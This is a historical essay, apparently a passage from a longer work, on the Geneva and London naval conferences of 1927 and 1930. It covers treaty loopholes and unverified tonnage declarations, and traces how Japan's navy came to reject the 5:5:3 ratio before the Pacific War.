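Forty-two of these forty-eight ships, all but four Japanese and two British ones, had a nominal displacement at or near 10,000 tons. The United States was entitled to five tons of battleships for every three of Japan's, but it had only two finished heavy cruisers to Japan's eight. According to Pen & Sword's *Warships After London*, France and Japan took particular advantage of the freedom to build cruisers and submarines to make up for their inferiority in battleships.

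The new cruisers, known as treaty cruisers, were awkward ships. An 8-inch shell weighed 250 pounds and needed machinery to load it, whereas a sailor could load a 100-pound 6-inch shell by hand. To fit heavy guns, large fuel tanks and powerful engines into 10,000 tons, designers saved weight on armour. By February 1926 the Admiralty official in charge of shipbuilding thought that Britain's new cruisers had too much weight in guns and too little protection, especially around the magazines. The British therefore went to Geneva hoping to stop the construction of treaty cruisers, even though they led the world in them.

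### Geneva, 1927

President Calvin Coolidge called the conference, which met from 20 June to 4 August. France and Italy declined to take part, although France sent observers. Hugh Gibson, the American ambassador to Belgium, proposed extending 5:5:3 to all the smaller ships. He suggested 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers each for Britain and the United States and 150,000 to 180,000 for Japan.

William Bridgeman, Britain's naval minister, accepted 5:5:3 only for cruisers with 8-inch guns. Once the powers had agreed on the number of these ships, he wanted all future cruisers to displace no more than 7,500 tons and carry 6-inch guns. He gave no total at first, but the British figures turned out to be seventy cruisers and about 600,000 tons, twice the top of the American range. The Americans replied that they would consider nothing above 400,000 tons.

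Both governments said they accepted parity, but the Americans meant an equal total tonnage that each navy could divide among ships as it liked. They wanted twenty-five cruisers of 10,000 tons. Under a ceiling of 400,000 tons, that would have left them 150,000 tons for smaller cruisers, enough for twenty ships of 7,500 tons. The British wanted fifteen large cruisers and fifty-five small ones. Under the same ceiling, their small cruisers could have averaged only about 4,500 tons, so equal tonnage would have denied Britain the number of ships it considered necessary. A ceiling of 600,000 tons would have suited Britain, but to reach equality the United States would have had to build far more than Congress was likely to fund.

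The British justified their seventy cruisers by need. Admiral Jellicoe, now a delegate, explained that a fleet required five cruisers for every three battleships, so Britain's fifteen battleships would need twenty-five. That left forty-five to protect trade, of which twelve would be refitting or refuelling at any time. The remaining thirty-three would have to cover 80,000 miles of sea routes, or about 2,500 miles each. Fanning points out that one cruiser could not protect 2,500 miles of ocean, so by Jellicoe's own figures seventy would not be enough either.

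Britain's figure of seventy cruisers depended on the size of other navies, although the Admiralty had said it did not. At a cabinet meeting in May, Winston Churchill, the finance minister, asked Admiral Beatty whether Britain would accept seventy American and seventy Japanese cruisers. Beatty said no, because he had based Britain's seventy on the estimated strength of the other navies. If each country had calculated its needs this way, no set of totals could have satisfied all three.

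The American case also had weaknesses. Admiral Hilary Jones, the other chief American delegate, compared American trade in the Pacific with Britain's sea communications, although the Far East accounted for only a tenth of American trade. Lord Lee, who had been Britain's naval minister during the Washington Conference, thought his government should grant parity because the Americans probably would not build up to it. He seems to have judged Congress correctly, since the United States had only two heavy cruisers in service by April 1930.

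The Americans had a good reason to resist the 6-inch gun. The Washington Treaty allowed countries to strengthen the decks of merchant ships in peacetime so the ships could carry 6-inch guns in war. Time's *International Cruiser Crux* reported the American view that, if new cruisers had to be small, more than forty fast British steamers would become potential cruisers. The United States had far fewer such ships.

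Japan wanted low totals and a better ratio. Its delegates disliked the word "ratio" so much that one joked about a five-franc fine for anyone who used it. At the full session in July, according to Papers Past, Admiral Saito Makoto suggested ten or fewer 10,000-ton cruisers each for Britain and the United States and seven or fewer for Japan. The British and Japanese then worked out a compromise that would have given the two larger navies 500,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers each and Japan 325,000, or 65 per cent of that amount. It allowed twelve heavy cruisers each for Britain and the United States and eight for Japan, and limited all other new cruisers to 6-inch guns.

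The American delegation advised Washington to reject this, chiefly because of the higher Japanese share, the smaller guns and a clause that let navies keep some old ships. Tonnage alone was no longer the main obstacle. Time reported that the British and Americans had agreed on 450,000 tons of cruisers as a basis but were still deadlocked. Lord Robert Cecil, who had led the British delegation with Bridgeman, resigned from the cabinet after the conference failed.

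Fanning blames Coolidge and the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, for leaving too much to their admirals. That is fair, but Hughes had also been in a stronger position in 1921, when he could offer to scrap fifteen new American capital ships. In 1927 the American navy had no finished treaty cruisers, and Congress had hardly entered the race to build them, yet the navy was asking Britain to give up ships in exchange for American restraint.

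### The London Treaty of 1930

Herbert Hoover and Ramsay MacDonald, who took office in 1929 as president and prime minister, both wanted an agreement. MacDonald reduced the British demand from seventy cruisers to fifty. Hoover had hoped for a "yardstick", a formula to compare ships of different sizes and gunpower, but the General Board told him that no formula could compare one class with another. MacDonald once estimated that a large cruiser was worth between two and a half and four and a half small ones.

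The General Board wanted twenty-one heavy cruisers. At the conference, which opened in January 1930, Admiral William Pratt persuaded the American delegates to accept eighteen, partly because a new 6-inch gun fired faster than the one the board had used in its comparisons. The treaty divided cruisers at a gun calibre of 6.1 inches, and those with larger guns became known as heavy cruisers and the rest as light cruisers. The table gives the tonnage limits from NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, with Japan's share calculated from them.

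| Type | United States (tons) | Britain (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan's share of American tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60.2% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70.0% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70.3% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.8% |

The British and Americans settled their argument over parity by giving the United States a choice. It could build eighteen heavy cruisers to Britain's fifteen and accept a smaller total cruiser tonnage. Or it could stop at fifteen and build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each of the other three, which would bring its total to 339,000 tons, the same as Britain's. Hoover presented the two totals as alternatives in a statement reproduced by The American Presidency Project. The negotiators had in effect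 agreed on a yardstick after all, at least for those three ships, by valuing a ton of heavy cruiser at about one and a half tons of light cruiser.

Hall (1982) argues in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* that the word "parity" allowed Britain to give up its naval supremacy with little friction or notice. Careful wording was also useful with Japan. According to a U.S. Senate document, Charles Adams, the American navy secretary, described one of his delegation's aims as "a satisfactory relation" between the American and Japanese navies, without mentioning a ratio.

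Japan's chief delegate, Wakatsuki Reijiro, went to London seeking an overall limit of 70 per cent of American tonnage, as Time reported. He fell about 1,300 tons short. Japan also wanted 70 per cent in heavy cruisers but was limited to 60. It got equality in submarines, but this meant a cut for its navy, which wanted to keep about 78,000 tons.

Senator David Reed and Ambassador Matsudaira Tsuneo got around the difficulty over heavy cruisers by delaying three American ships. The United States planned to have fifteen heavy cruisers by 1935, but it could not finish the sixteenth before 1936, the seventeenth before 1937 or the eighteenth before 1938. With its full 108,400 tons, Japan would therefore have heavy-cruiser tonnage equal to 72 per cent of the American total in 1935 and 68 per cent at the end of 1936, when the treaty expired. The ratio would not fall to 60 per cent until 1938.

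The powers also agreed to hold another conference in 1935 and that nothing in the London Treaty would prejudice any country's position there. Japan could accept 60 per cent on paper, keep roughly 70 per cent in practice and reopen the question before the last American ships were ready. The arrangement was clever, but the Japanese government had to defend a figure that its navy had rejected, and a political crisis followed in Tokyo.

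Under the treaty, Britain also agreed to remove five capital ships from service, the United States three and Japan one, which left them with fifteen, fifteen and nine. The three navies would reach 5:5:3 in numbers of ships by 1933, about three years earlier than the Washington schedule required. They postponed building any replacement battleships until after 1936.

France and Italy did not accept limits on their total tonnage of smaller ships. Any of the three larger powers could exceed its own limits to protect itself against French or Italian building, after telling the other two why. Those two could then build in proportion.

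### Loopholes and violations

Some navies used loopholes in the tonnage rules, building ships that kept to the wording of a treaty but weakened its purpose. Others violated the rules by building ships heavier than the treaty allowed and reporting a lower tonnage.

Britain used a loophole for the Nelson and the Rodney, the two new battleships that Balfour had obtained. The crew could fill compartments in their hulls with water to absorb a torpedo explosion. The treaty excluded fuel and boiler water from standard displacement, and the British left out this protective water too. Each ship displaced about 34,000 tons without it, and the water is usually estimated at more than 2,000 tons, so including it would have put them over the 35,000-ton limit. The British reading was defensible but generous to Britain, because the treaty's definition, printed in Harding and Hughes, did not mention protective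 water but did include equipment "intended to be carried in war".

The American carriers Lexington and Saratoga were closer to a violation than a loophole. They displaced about 36,000 tons each, against the 33,000 that the treaty allowed for carriers converted from unwanted capital ships. The American navy justified the difference with a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against aircraft and submarines. This interpretation was weak, because the clause covered the rebuilding of "retained" ships and "existing tonnage", and the Americans were still building these two. The navy also counted them at 33,000 tons each against its total carrier allowance, which left it 6,000 more tons for other carriers.

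Japan found a much clearer loophole in the Washington Treaty's definition of an aircraft carrier, which covered only ships of more than 10,000 tons. Smaller carriers did not count towards Japan's limit of 81,000 tons, of which two large converted carriers had already taken up about 54,000. In 1929 Japan began the Ryujo, with a planned displacement of about 8,000 tons. The London Treaty closed the loophole the next year by counting carriers of any size. The navy meanwhile added a second hangar so that the Ryujo could carry more aircraft, which made the ship so top-heavy that it needed rebuilding soon after it entered service.

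The London Treaty created a similar loophole by exempting surface warships of 600 tons or less. Japan responded by building torpedo boats just under that limit with nearly the armament of a destroyer. One of them, the Tomozuru, capsized in a storm in 1934.

Italy broke the 10,000-ton cruiser limit outright. It tried to keep its early treaty cruisers, the Trento class, near the limit, but it then gave the Zara class much heavier armour, and all four ships exceeded 11,000 tons. Japan's first four cruisers designed to the limit also weighed around 11,000 tons, at least partly because their designers had miscalculated the weights. The first American treaty cruisers weighed only about 9,100 tons because their designers had been too cautious. Ships that counted as equal under the treaty could therefore differ in weight by a fifth.

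### Notification without inspection

The Washington Treaty relied on governments to report the weight and dimensions of their new battleships and carriers. The London Treaty extended this to smaller warships and required a report within one month of starting each ship and another within one month of completing it. No foreign inspector could board a ship or visit a yard to check the figures. Other governments relied on reports from their naval attachés, newspapers and passing ships.

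Battleships were easy to count. The three largest navies had fifty between them in 1922, the treaty named every one, and a new one would spend about three years in a shipyard. None of the three navies built an extra battleship in secret while the treaty lasted. In 1927 William Shearer, a publicist paid by American shipbuilders, claimed that Britain was over its battleship limit, and the *New York Times* repeated the charge. The British protested to the State Department, and anyone could check the claim by comparing the ships in service with the published list.

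France committed the plainest breach of the battleship totals, and did so openly. It was allowed to lay down 70,000 tons of new battleships before the treaty expired, but starting the Richelieu in 1935 brought its total to about 88,000. When Britain objected, the French government pointed out that Britain had just disregarded the Treaty of Versailles by making its own naval agreement with Germany. The other powers had enough information about the breach but no way to make France stop.

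A ship's weight was much harder to check than the number of ships. A cruiser about 600 feet long and 65 feet wide sinks roughly an inch deeper for every 65 tons aboard, so 1,000 tons over the limit would lower it by about 15 inches. Its fuel, which did not count toward the limit, could weigh more than 2,000 tons, so an observer on the quayside could not tell an overweight cruiser from a legal one with full tanks. Navies could hide excess weight in this way even on battleships. Italy began the Littorio in 1934 as a 35,000-ton ship, but it weighed more than 40,000 tons when finished.

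Experts sometimes guessed that a cruiser was heavier than its government admitted. In the 1930s Japan declared a displacement of 8,500 tons for the Mogami, a cruiser with fifteen 6.1-inch guns. Britain's chief naval designer is supposed to have said that the Japanese were either building their ships out of cardboard or lying. The Mogami was at least 1,000 tons heavier than declared. In 1936 British dockyard staff at Gibraltar discovered that the Italian cruiser Gorizia, which had come in for repairs after an explosion, was well over the treaty limit, but Britain made no public protest.

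Ernest May recalls in his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer that Harold and Margaret Sprout, whose 1940 book was the first serious history of the conference, urged later negotiators to police performance and rely less on good will. Inspection would have helped most with cruisers, because inspectors could have detected excess weight in dock that an observer on the quay could not see. If all twelve Japanese heavy cruisers had been a tenth overweight, Japan's real share under the London limits would have been 66 per cent instead of 60.

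## Why Japan came to reject the ratio

By 1930 the Japanese navy had much of what it had asked for in 1921. The London Treaty allowed it almost 70 per cent of American tonnage in cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and the United States still could not fortify Guam or the Philippines. Japan nevertheless gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the Washington Treaty, and in January 1936 its delegates walked out of the conference called to negotiate a replacement.

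Japanese opponents of the ratio complained that 60 per cent was too little to win the war they expected, that the figure ranked Japan below the Western powers, and that Britain and the United States had forced it on Japan. A larger share would have answered the military complaint but done little about the other two.

### Sixty per cent and the expected battle

The treaty held the Japanese navy to 60 per cent of American strength in battleships. The navy thought it needed 70 per cent, so it looked for ways to weaken the American fleet before the main battle. In 1923 its planners gave this task to large, fast submarines, which would attack the fleet throughout its voyage. Sadao Asada, whose chapter in Goldstein and Maurer draws on Japanese naval papers, found that the plan for 1926 put the main battle about 45 days after war began. The navy later added heavy cruisers to the scheme, which is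 why it fought so hard over cruisers and submarines at the London conference.

The other remedy was training. Kato Kanji, the naval expert who had opposed the treaty in Washington, took command of the main fleet in December 1926 and ordered constant night exercises. On a moonless night in August 1927, two collisions involving four warships caused 120 casualties. Kato told his commanders afterwards that the navy had put all its energy into such drills since accepting the ratio, and that they must do even more.

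The Americans gave Kato some cause for alarm. In 1925 Admiral Coontz took fifty-six ships, including twelve battleships, on a cruise to Australia and New Zealand, which Kato saw as a full rehearsal for an attack across the Pacific. In December 1929 the planners of the Naval General Staff, the body that prepared for war, argued that new 10,000-ton cruisers had the range to link America's scattered bases, from the Aleutians to Samoa, and that Japan was losing the protection of distance. By then Kato had decided that even 70 per cent was not enough.

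The military complaint was reasonable if Japan had to prepare for a war with the United States, since American officers had reached much the same figures. Some Japanese admirals doubted that it had to. In September 1928 a committee under Vice-Admiral Nomura Kichisaburo reported that relations with the United States had improved so much that no remaining dispute was serious enough to cause a war. It called the Washington Treaty "on the whole advantageous" to Japan, because it restrained two much richer countries. A dissent attached to the report predicted war over the China market. Both sides agreed on the strength Japan would need in a war, and both wanted 70 per cent in smaller ships.

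### A lower place among the powers

At the Paris peace conference in 1919, Japan asked for a clause on racial equality in the covenant of the League of Nations. Australia, which kept out Asian immigrants, led the opposition. Eleven of the commission's seventeen votes were in favour, but President Wilson, the chairman, ruled that the clause needed unanimity, so it failed. Two and a half years later, Hughes offered Japan three capital ships for every five allowed to Britain and five to America.

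The American Spirit's *Japan Resents the Washington Setback* (1922) reprints a Japanese writer's complaint that his country had had its "hands and feet cut off" at the conference. He was angry about the ratio, the lost alliance with Britain, and the Japanese delegates' failure to raise the treatment of Japanese people in America. He thought Japan's rulers were generous to Westerners out of fear.

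The United States barred Japanese immigrants in 1924. Its new immigration act gave most countries a yearly quota but excluded anyone whose race made them ineligible for American citizenship, and the Supreme Court had ruled in 1922 that this included the Japanese. Japan's quota would have been tiny, and its government had already restricted the emigration of labourers for sixteen years, so the exclusion had much less effect on immigration than on Japanese opinion of the United States. Kato Kanji and his supporters could now present the ratio as part of a pattern of American discrimination against Japan.

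In *Images in Perspective*, a study of the Japanese press at the time of the conference, Graffagna (1984) finds that newspapers regularly expressed both fear of American power and a wish for Japan to be treated as an equal. He warns that the newspapers are an imperfect measure of popular feeling because the navy was campaigning to frighten editors and the public.

Kato Kanji had regarded equality as Japan's right since 1921. In February 1930 he wrote to a colleague at the London conference that the issue was "no longer our naval power per se but our national prestige and credibility". If he meant this, 70 per cent could not have satisfied him for long, because Japan's allowance would still have been smaller than America's.

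### Who had set the figure

Hughes had chosen the ratio and never moved from it, and Britain had backed him. The Japanese navy drew a lesson about negotiating tactics from this. In 1925 a committee preparing for the next conference wrote that Japan must never again face "joint Anglo-American coercion". It recommended that Japan get the other powers to recognise its demands before any conference met, and prepare Japanese opinion to support its delegates. The committee also suggested opening with a claim to equality and settling for 80 per cent, but the navy kept to its demand for 70 per cent.

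Japan tried to follow this advice in 1929, when its diplomats sought an understanding on a 70 per cent ratio before the London conference. They failed, and the delegates again met Britain and the United States without a prior agreement.

In 1931 Herbert Yardley's memoir made the American codebreaking public. The Japanese translation sold more than 30,000 copies, well above the book's sales in the United States. Japanese readers could now believe that Japan had failed to get the 70 per cent ratio it wanted because the Americans had been reading its coded messages. The codebreaking had probably made little difference to the result, but it was a deception by the host of the conference, and it gave critics of the treaty a concrete grievance.

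Still, the revelation came nine years after the treaty and a year after the worst of the quarrel over London, so it cannot have caused the opposition. Some of the indignation was also deliberate. In the same letter of February 1930, Kato asked his colleague to send home "more and more telegrams about Anglo-American oppression", because they would stir up the public and stiffen the government's resolve.

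### The case for keeping the treaty

Kato Tomosaburo defended the treaty first on financial grounds. As navy minister, he had told a Diet committee in February 1919 that Japan could not compete with the United States even if it tried. In a message he dictated in Washington for his deputy in Tokyo, he argued that national defence was not a matter for the armed forces alone. A modern war needed money, and only the United States could lend Japan enough. He concluded that Japan should keep a fleet it could afford, build up its industry and avoid war with America through diplomacy.

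The treaty also limited the United States. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* notes that Kato recognized that mutual cuts would make the American fleet less of a threat in the Pacific. Takahashi Korekiyo, who became prime minister after the murder of Hara Kei, welcomed the savings. According to The National Interest, he told the Diet that the conference would leave "a little surplus for the future", and he wanted to spend more on education and public works.

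Yamamoto Isoroku, the admiral who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, argued that the ratio suited Japan because the agreement was "a treaty to restrict the other parties". He had served at the embassy in Washington, and said that anyone who had seen the car factories of Detroit and the oilfields of Texas knew that Japan could not win a naval race with America.

However, Yamamoto did not always support naval limits. At the London conference in 1930, he bitterly opposed the compromise on smaller ships. When a finance ministry official brought up the cost of a naval race, Yamamoto threatened to smack him in the face if he said another word. He also looked forward to a day when Britain and the United States would be "kowtowing" to Japan, in a remark quoted by The National Interest, and wanted rapid progress in naval aviation to bring it about. He may have thought that limiting battleships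 restrained the Americans, while limiting submarines and cruisers took away the weapons Japan needed most. His views would then be coherent, but he still would not have been a supporter of the whole treaty system.

Kato Kanji saw American wealth as a reason to reject the ratio. He argued that because the United States could outbuild Japan once a war began, it would have the advantage even if the two fleets were equal in peacetime, and a ratio of 60 per cent would increase that advantage. He also believed that the Americans wanted to dominate China and that only the Japanese navy was stopping them.

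This was a serious argument about war, but without a treaty the United States could also build as much as it liked in peacetime, and Japan might end up with less than 60 per cent. Kato's policy of leaving the treaty could improve Japan's position only if Congress refused to pay for more ships. Congress had refused for most of the 1920s, so the bet had some basis.

### The Treaty Faction and the Fleet Faction

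Historians call the two camps in the navy the Treaty Faction and the Fleet Faction, although neither had a formal membership. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) places opposition to naval limits chiefly in the Naval General Staff and acceptance of them in the Navy Ministry's leadership. The ministry's officers dealt with budgets, parliament and foreign governments, while the General Staff prepared to fight the American fleet. By 1930 many of the leading figures had spent their careers almost entirely in one institution or the other.

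Kato Tomosaburo saw the danger, and during the Washington Conference he considered opening the post of navy minister to civilians and putting the General Staff firmly under the minister. He became prime minister in June 1922 but was already ill with cancer, and he died in August 1923 without making either change. Meanwhile, the army and navy staffs had rewritten the national defence policy and consulted him only after they had agreed on it. The new version, of February 1923, came a year after Japan signed the treaty and contradicted the reasoning Kato had followed in negotiating it. In it, the staffs made the United States the chief enemy for both services and predicted that a clash would come sooner or later, with American economic policy in China and racial prejudice among the causes.

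The cuts also turned naval officers against the treaty. The Naval Academy admitted less than a fifth as many cadets in 1922 as in 1921, and many serving officers lost their posts. Kato Kanji, by then vice-chief of the General Staff, built a following among younger officers with help from Suetsugu Nobumasa, who had worked out the submarine strategy.

The balance between the two sides in the Japanese navy was already shifting in 1927. Japan's delegates at Geneva worked out a compromise with the British at 65 per cent, but Osumi Mineo, the deputy navy minister and an ally of Kato Kanji, ordered them to withdraw it and warned that failure to win 70 per cent might eventually force Japan to fight. The conference failed before the two sides had to settle their differences.

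### The supreme-command dispute of 1930

The compromise reached at London on 13 March 1930 gave Japan almost exactly the overall ratio it sought, but less than the navy wanted in heavy cruisers and submarines. The chief delegate, Wakatsuki Reijiro, thought these were the best terms he could get and was ready to resign if Tokyo rejected them. Kato Kanji, now chief of the Naval General Staff, said the Americans were offering the crust of a pie without the filling.

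The delegation in London was deeply divided. Wakatsuki sent his most confidential telegrams through the ambassador to keep them from his naval colleagues, but the navy's codebreakers read them. The naval advisers sent dissenting reports home without telling Wakatsuki. Takarabe Takeshi, the navy minister and a fellow delegate, signed the telegram recommending the compromise and then urged the government to hold out, even if the conference failed.

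Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi was running the Navy Ministry in Takarabe's absence. On 25 March he told the deputy minister, Yamanashi Katsunoshin, that he would not let the conference fail, "though I lose my life itself". Two days later Emperor Hirohito told Hamaguchi to do everything he could to conclude the treaty quickly. On 1 April the cabinet sent its acceptance to London.

Kato Kanji had not agreed, and his supporters claimed that the government could not act without him. Japan's constitution of 1889 gave the emperor supreme command of the army and navy, which the service staffs exercised in his name, free of the cabinet. A separate article gave him the power to set the size of the forces in peacetime. The government held that he used this second power on the advice of his ministers, because the size of a fleet was a matter of budgets and foreign policy. Hori Teikichi, who ran the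 Navy Ministry's Naval Affairs Bureau, agreed. Kato's supporters replied that nobody could plan a battle without deciding how many ships to have, so the size of the fleet was part of supreme command and the government had violated the emperor's rights.

The government had the stronger legal argument. If the staffs could veto any number of ships they thought too small, they would control much of the national budget and every arms treaty. But the constitution did not say where command ended. When the Diet met in late April, the main opposition party, the Seiyukai, used the dispute against the government by taking up the navy's case. Its leader, Inukai Tsuyoshi, was an experienced parliamentarian, yet he was attacking the cabinet's authority to decide the size of the navy, the principle that parliamentary governments needed most.

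In *Letter of YAMANASHI Katsunoshin to SAITO Makoto*, Yamanashi told a senior admiral that the heart of the problem was "exceedingly subtle" and that he was sending a captain to explain it in person. The letter is dated 1 May and probably belongs to this crisis. Yamanashi had reason to be careful about what he put on paper, and the head of the Tokyo police later told him he was lucky to be alive.

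Kato resigned in June, and Hamaguchi pushed the treaty through to ratification in October. But in July the Supreme Military Council, which advised the emperor, had formally recorded that the navy opposed keeping the London Treaty after it expired in 1936. The emperor had tried unsuccessfully to get an assurance that the navy would not limit Japan's options at the next conference.

On 14 November 1930 a young ultranationalist shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo Station, accusing him of violating the supreme command. Hamaguchi never fully recovered and died the following August. In May 1932 a group led by young naval officers murdered Inukai, who was by then prime minister. Three of the officers came from the Naval Academy classes hit hardest by the cuts of 1922.

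The Fleet Faction then took control through appointments. Osumi became navy minister in January 1933, and that year the General Staff gained much more say over the size of the fleet. Over the next two years he forced out the senior officers most committed to the treaties, including Yamanashi, Hori and Sakonji Seizo, the chief naval adviser at London. Sakonji had opposed the London compromise, so even slight sympathy for naval limits could end a career. Saito Makoto, an admiral and by then prime minister, said in 1933 that the whole upheaval went back to Kato Kanji's hatred of what Kato Tomosaburo had done at Washington.

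### Manchuria and the public campaign

In September 1931 Japanese army units seized Manchuria, in north-eastern China, without orders from Tokyo. The United States and the League of Nations refused to recognise the result, and in March 1933 Japan gave notice that it would leave the League. The army's seizure of Manchuria changed the argument over the naval ratio. Japan had promised at Washington to respect China's territory, and now held a large part of that territory against American objections. A war with the United States looked much more likely than it had to the Nomura committee in 1928, so a fleet built to fight one was easier to justify.

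The navy also changed how it spoke to the public. In the 1920s well-connected journalists had argued the two factions' cases, according to *Return to great power competition*, a chapter on the navy's public relations. The navy lost control of this debate after the London conference and the seizure of Manchuria, and in the middle of 1933 it began to address the public directly.

The government was moving the same way. At the end of January 1934 the foreign minister, Hirota Koki, spoke in the Diet about the coming naval conference. *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, a telegram from the American embassy in Tokyo, quoted him as saying, "I doubt whether it is rational to limit naval strength by ratios." He also doubted that such an agreement would help world peace. Hirota said Japan had not yet decided its policy, but he had questioned the principle of a ratio rather than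 the figure.

By October Tokyo had a plan for promoting that position. It survives among documents collected for the Tokyo war crimes trials, in a file that opens with the Board of Information's *Official Announcements Concerning Foreign Relations* (1943). Officials were to say that every country had a right to the forces it needed, that Japan wanted reductions, and that it hoped to replace the Washington Treaty with a fairer one. In attached papers, the navy called the existing limits a "discriminating ratio" and a constant menace to Japan, and concluded from Manchuria that an international conference might refuse a just claim.

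The plan called for ministries to discourage articles that mentioned disagreement between them, which suggests that some disagreement remained in 1934.

Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, asks why the government adopted the navy's demands despite the great risk. The events of the previous four years explain much of the decision. A gunman had shot a prime minister who overruled the General Staff, and the officers who had helped that prime minister were leaving the service. Okada Keisuke, whose government decided to end the Washington Treaty in late 1934, was the admiral who had helped to save the London Treaty in 1930 by mediating between the two sides.

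### The demand for a common upper limit

Japan presented its alternative to the ratio in October 1934, at preliminary talks with Britain and the United States in London. Its naval delegate, Yamamoto Isoroku, proposed the same upper limit on total tonnage for each of the three navies, which each could divide among types of ship as it liked. Japan also wanted to abolish or sharply reduce battleships, aircraft carriers and heavy cruisers, which it described as offensive weapons. It presented the scheme as a way to ensure that no country could threaten another.

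A low common ceiling would have put nearly all the cuts on Britain and the United States. If the three governments had set it at Japan's existing capital-ship allowance of 315,000 tons, Japan would have given up nothing, while Britain and the United States would each have given up 210,000 tons, or 40 per cent of what the treaty allowed them.

The effect of equal fleets on the military balance depended on where they met. Under the American rule of thumb for how much strength a fleet lost with distance, if both fleets started with a strength of 10 and met off the Philippines, the Americans, coming from Hawaii, would have about 5 and the Japanese 8.6. Off Hawaii, the Americans would have 10 and the Japanese between 6 and 7. Each navy would be clearly stronger near home, which is what the Japanese said they wanted. But Japan's home waters were close to China, the Philippines and the European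 colonies in South-East Asia, and the United States and Britain would have had to give up any serious hope of defending them. The American claim that equal fleets would give Japan superiority rested on this.

Japan's stated aims are also hard to reconcile with its plans. In the same month that it proposed to cut offensive weapons, the Naval General Staff asked its designers for a battleship with 18-inch guns, larger than any other navy had in service. The staff may have regarded the ship as insurance in case the talks failed. But in the attached papers, the navy was already confident that Japan could look after itself without a treaty.

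The British looked for wording that would spare Japanese pride and leave the balance much as it was. They suggested that each government announce its own building programme for some years ahead, so that no treaty would have to state a ratio. This might have met the complaint about rank, but it could not satisfy the Japanese navy, which also wanted more ships, and the Americans insisted on keeping the ratio.

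Japan gave formal notice on 29 December 1934, so the Washington Treaty would end for all five powers at the close of 1936. When the full conference opened in London on 9 December 1935, the Japanese delegation again asked for a common upper limit. The other powers refused, and on 15 January 1936 the Japanese walked out. In March, Britain, the United States and France signed a treaty that limited the size of ships and guns but set no totals. It capped new battleships at 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, but allowed guns of up to 16 inches if Japan or Italy stayed out.

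### Grew's forecast

Two days before Japan gave notice, Grew (1934) sent Washington a long dispatch, *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, which has the same title as his telegram. He admitted that he was guessing, but he thought that "Japan will under no circumstances invite a race in naval armaments". He expected the Japanese to come back with new proposals within two years, before the treaty ran out, once they saw that the United States would not give up the ratio and was actually building its fleet up to the treaty limits.

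His main reason was the budget. He did not see how Japan could pay for a fleet as large as America's. Japan planned to spend about 2,193 million yen in 1935–36, about 47 per cent of it on the army and navy. He estimated that the national debt would reach 9,880 million yen in 1936, not far below the 1930 national income of 10,635 million. Taxes were already heavy, Manchuria was expensive, and much of the population needed relief.

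Grew also thought Japan had based its policy on the belief that the Americans would never build all the ships the treaty allowed them. The last two administrations had encouraged that belief by building little. He recommended that the United States build up to the limits quickly and then keep the same ratio after the treaty ended, whatever it cost.

Each side expected finances or politics to limit the other's shipbuilding. The Japanese papers of October 1934 told officials that, given conditions in the other countries, a building race need not follow if the talks failed, and that the public should not fear one.

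Grew was right that Japan could not afford the race, but he was wrong to think this would stop it. His forecast assumed that somebody in Tokyo could make the armed forces keep to a budget. Takahashi, by then finance minister again, was trying to do so, and said he would resist higher naval spending even if Japan left the treaties. Rebel soldiers broke into his house on 26 February 1936, six weeks after the walk-out, and killed him in his bed. His successors gave the army and navy much more money.

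In the same dispatch, Grew warned that the navy envied the army's success in Manchuria and wanted to match it to keep its standing with the public. He wrote that the armed forces were capable of overriding the government and leading the country to "national suicide". These warnings were a better guide to what followed than his forecast about ships. They should have made him less sure of that forecast, but he did not change it.

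### Building after the treaty

The Japanese navy could not build as many battleships as the United States, so it tried to build better ones. It began the Yamato in November 1937 and a sister ship, the Musashi, the following March. Each displaced more than 60,000 tons, nearly twice the old limit, and carried nine 18-inch guns. The navy hoped the Americans would be unable to match their size, because ships that large could not pass through the Panama Canal. It also laid down two large aircraft carriers, the Shokaku and the Zuikaku.

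The Japanese navy kept the Yamato's size and guns secret. In February 1938 Britain, the United States and France asked Japan to confirm that it was not building ships over 35,000 tons. Japan would not say, and the three governments raised their own limit to 45,000 tons later that year. The old treaty would have required Japan to report the ship's dimensions, but without it the other governments had to plan for the largest ships Japan might be building.

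The United States began its first new battleships in October 1937 and June 1938. Congress approved a 20 per cent increase in the fleet in May 1938, and in July 1940, a month after France fell to Germany, it authorised another 1,325,000 tons of warships. That addition alone exceeded the total of about 1,186,000 tons that the Washington and London treaties had allowed the United States for capital ships, carriers, cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

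The table compares the larger ships in service when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. It leaves out small carriers, of which Japan had several.

| Type | United States | Japan | Japan's share of the American number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships and battlecruisers | 17 | 10 | 59% |
| Large aircraft carriers | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| Heavy cruisers | 18 | 18 | 100% |

Five years after the treaty expired, Japan still had about three battleships for every five American ones, because neither side had finished many new ones. Japan's new battleship Yamato entered service nine days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Japan had done much better in carriers and cruisers, and the total tonnage of its warships was about 70 per cent of the American figure, the ratio its navy had wanted since 1907. The Americans also had to keep part of their fleet in the Atlantic, so Japan's position in the Pacific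 was stronger still.

Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall to 65 per cent of American tonnage in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944, as the ships that Congress had ordered came into service. The treaties had allowed Japan about 64 per cent across all the types they limited. Japan's withdrawal from the treaties did not cause all of this decline. The act of 1940 was also a response to Germany, and the United States would probably have found a way out of the limits by then. But Kato Tomosaburo had said in 1919 that Japan could not keep up in an open race, and the navy's forecast now supported his view. Between Pearl Harbor and Japan's surrender in 1945, the United States commissioned eight new battleships and seventeen large carriers of the Essex class alone, while Japan commissioned two battleships, the Yamato and the Musashi, and lost both.

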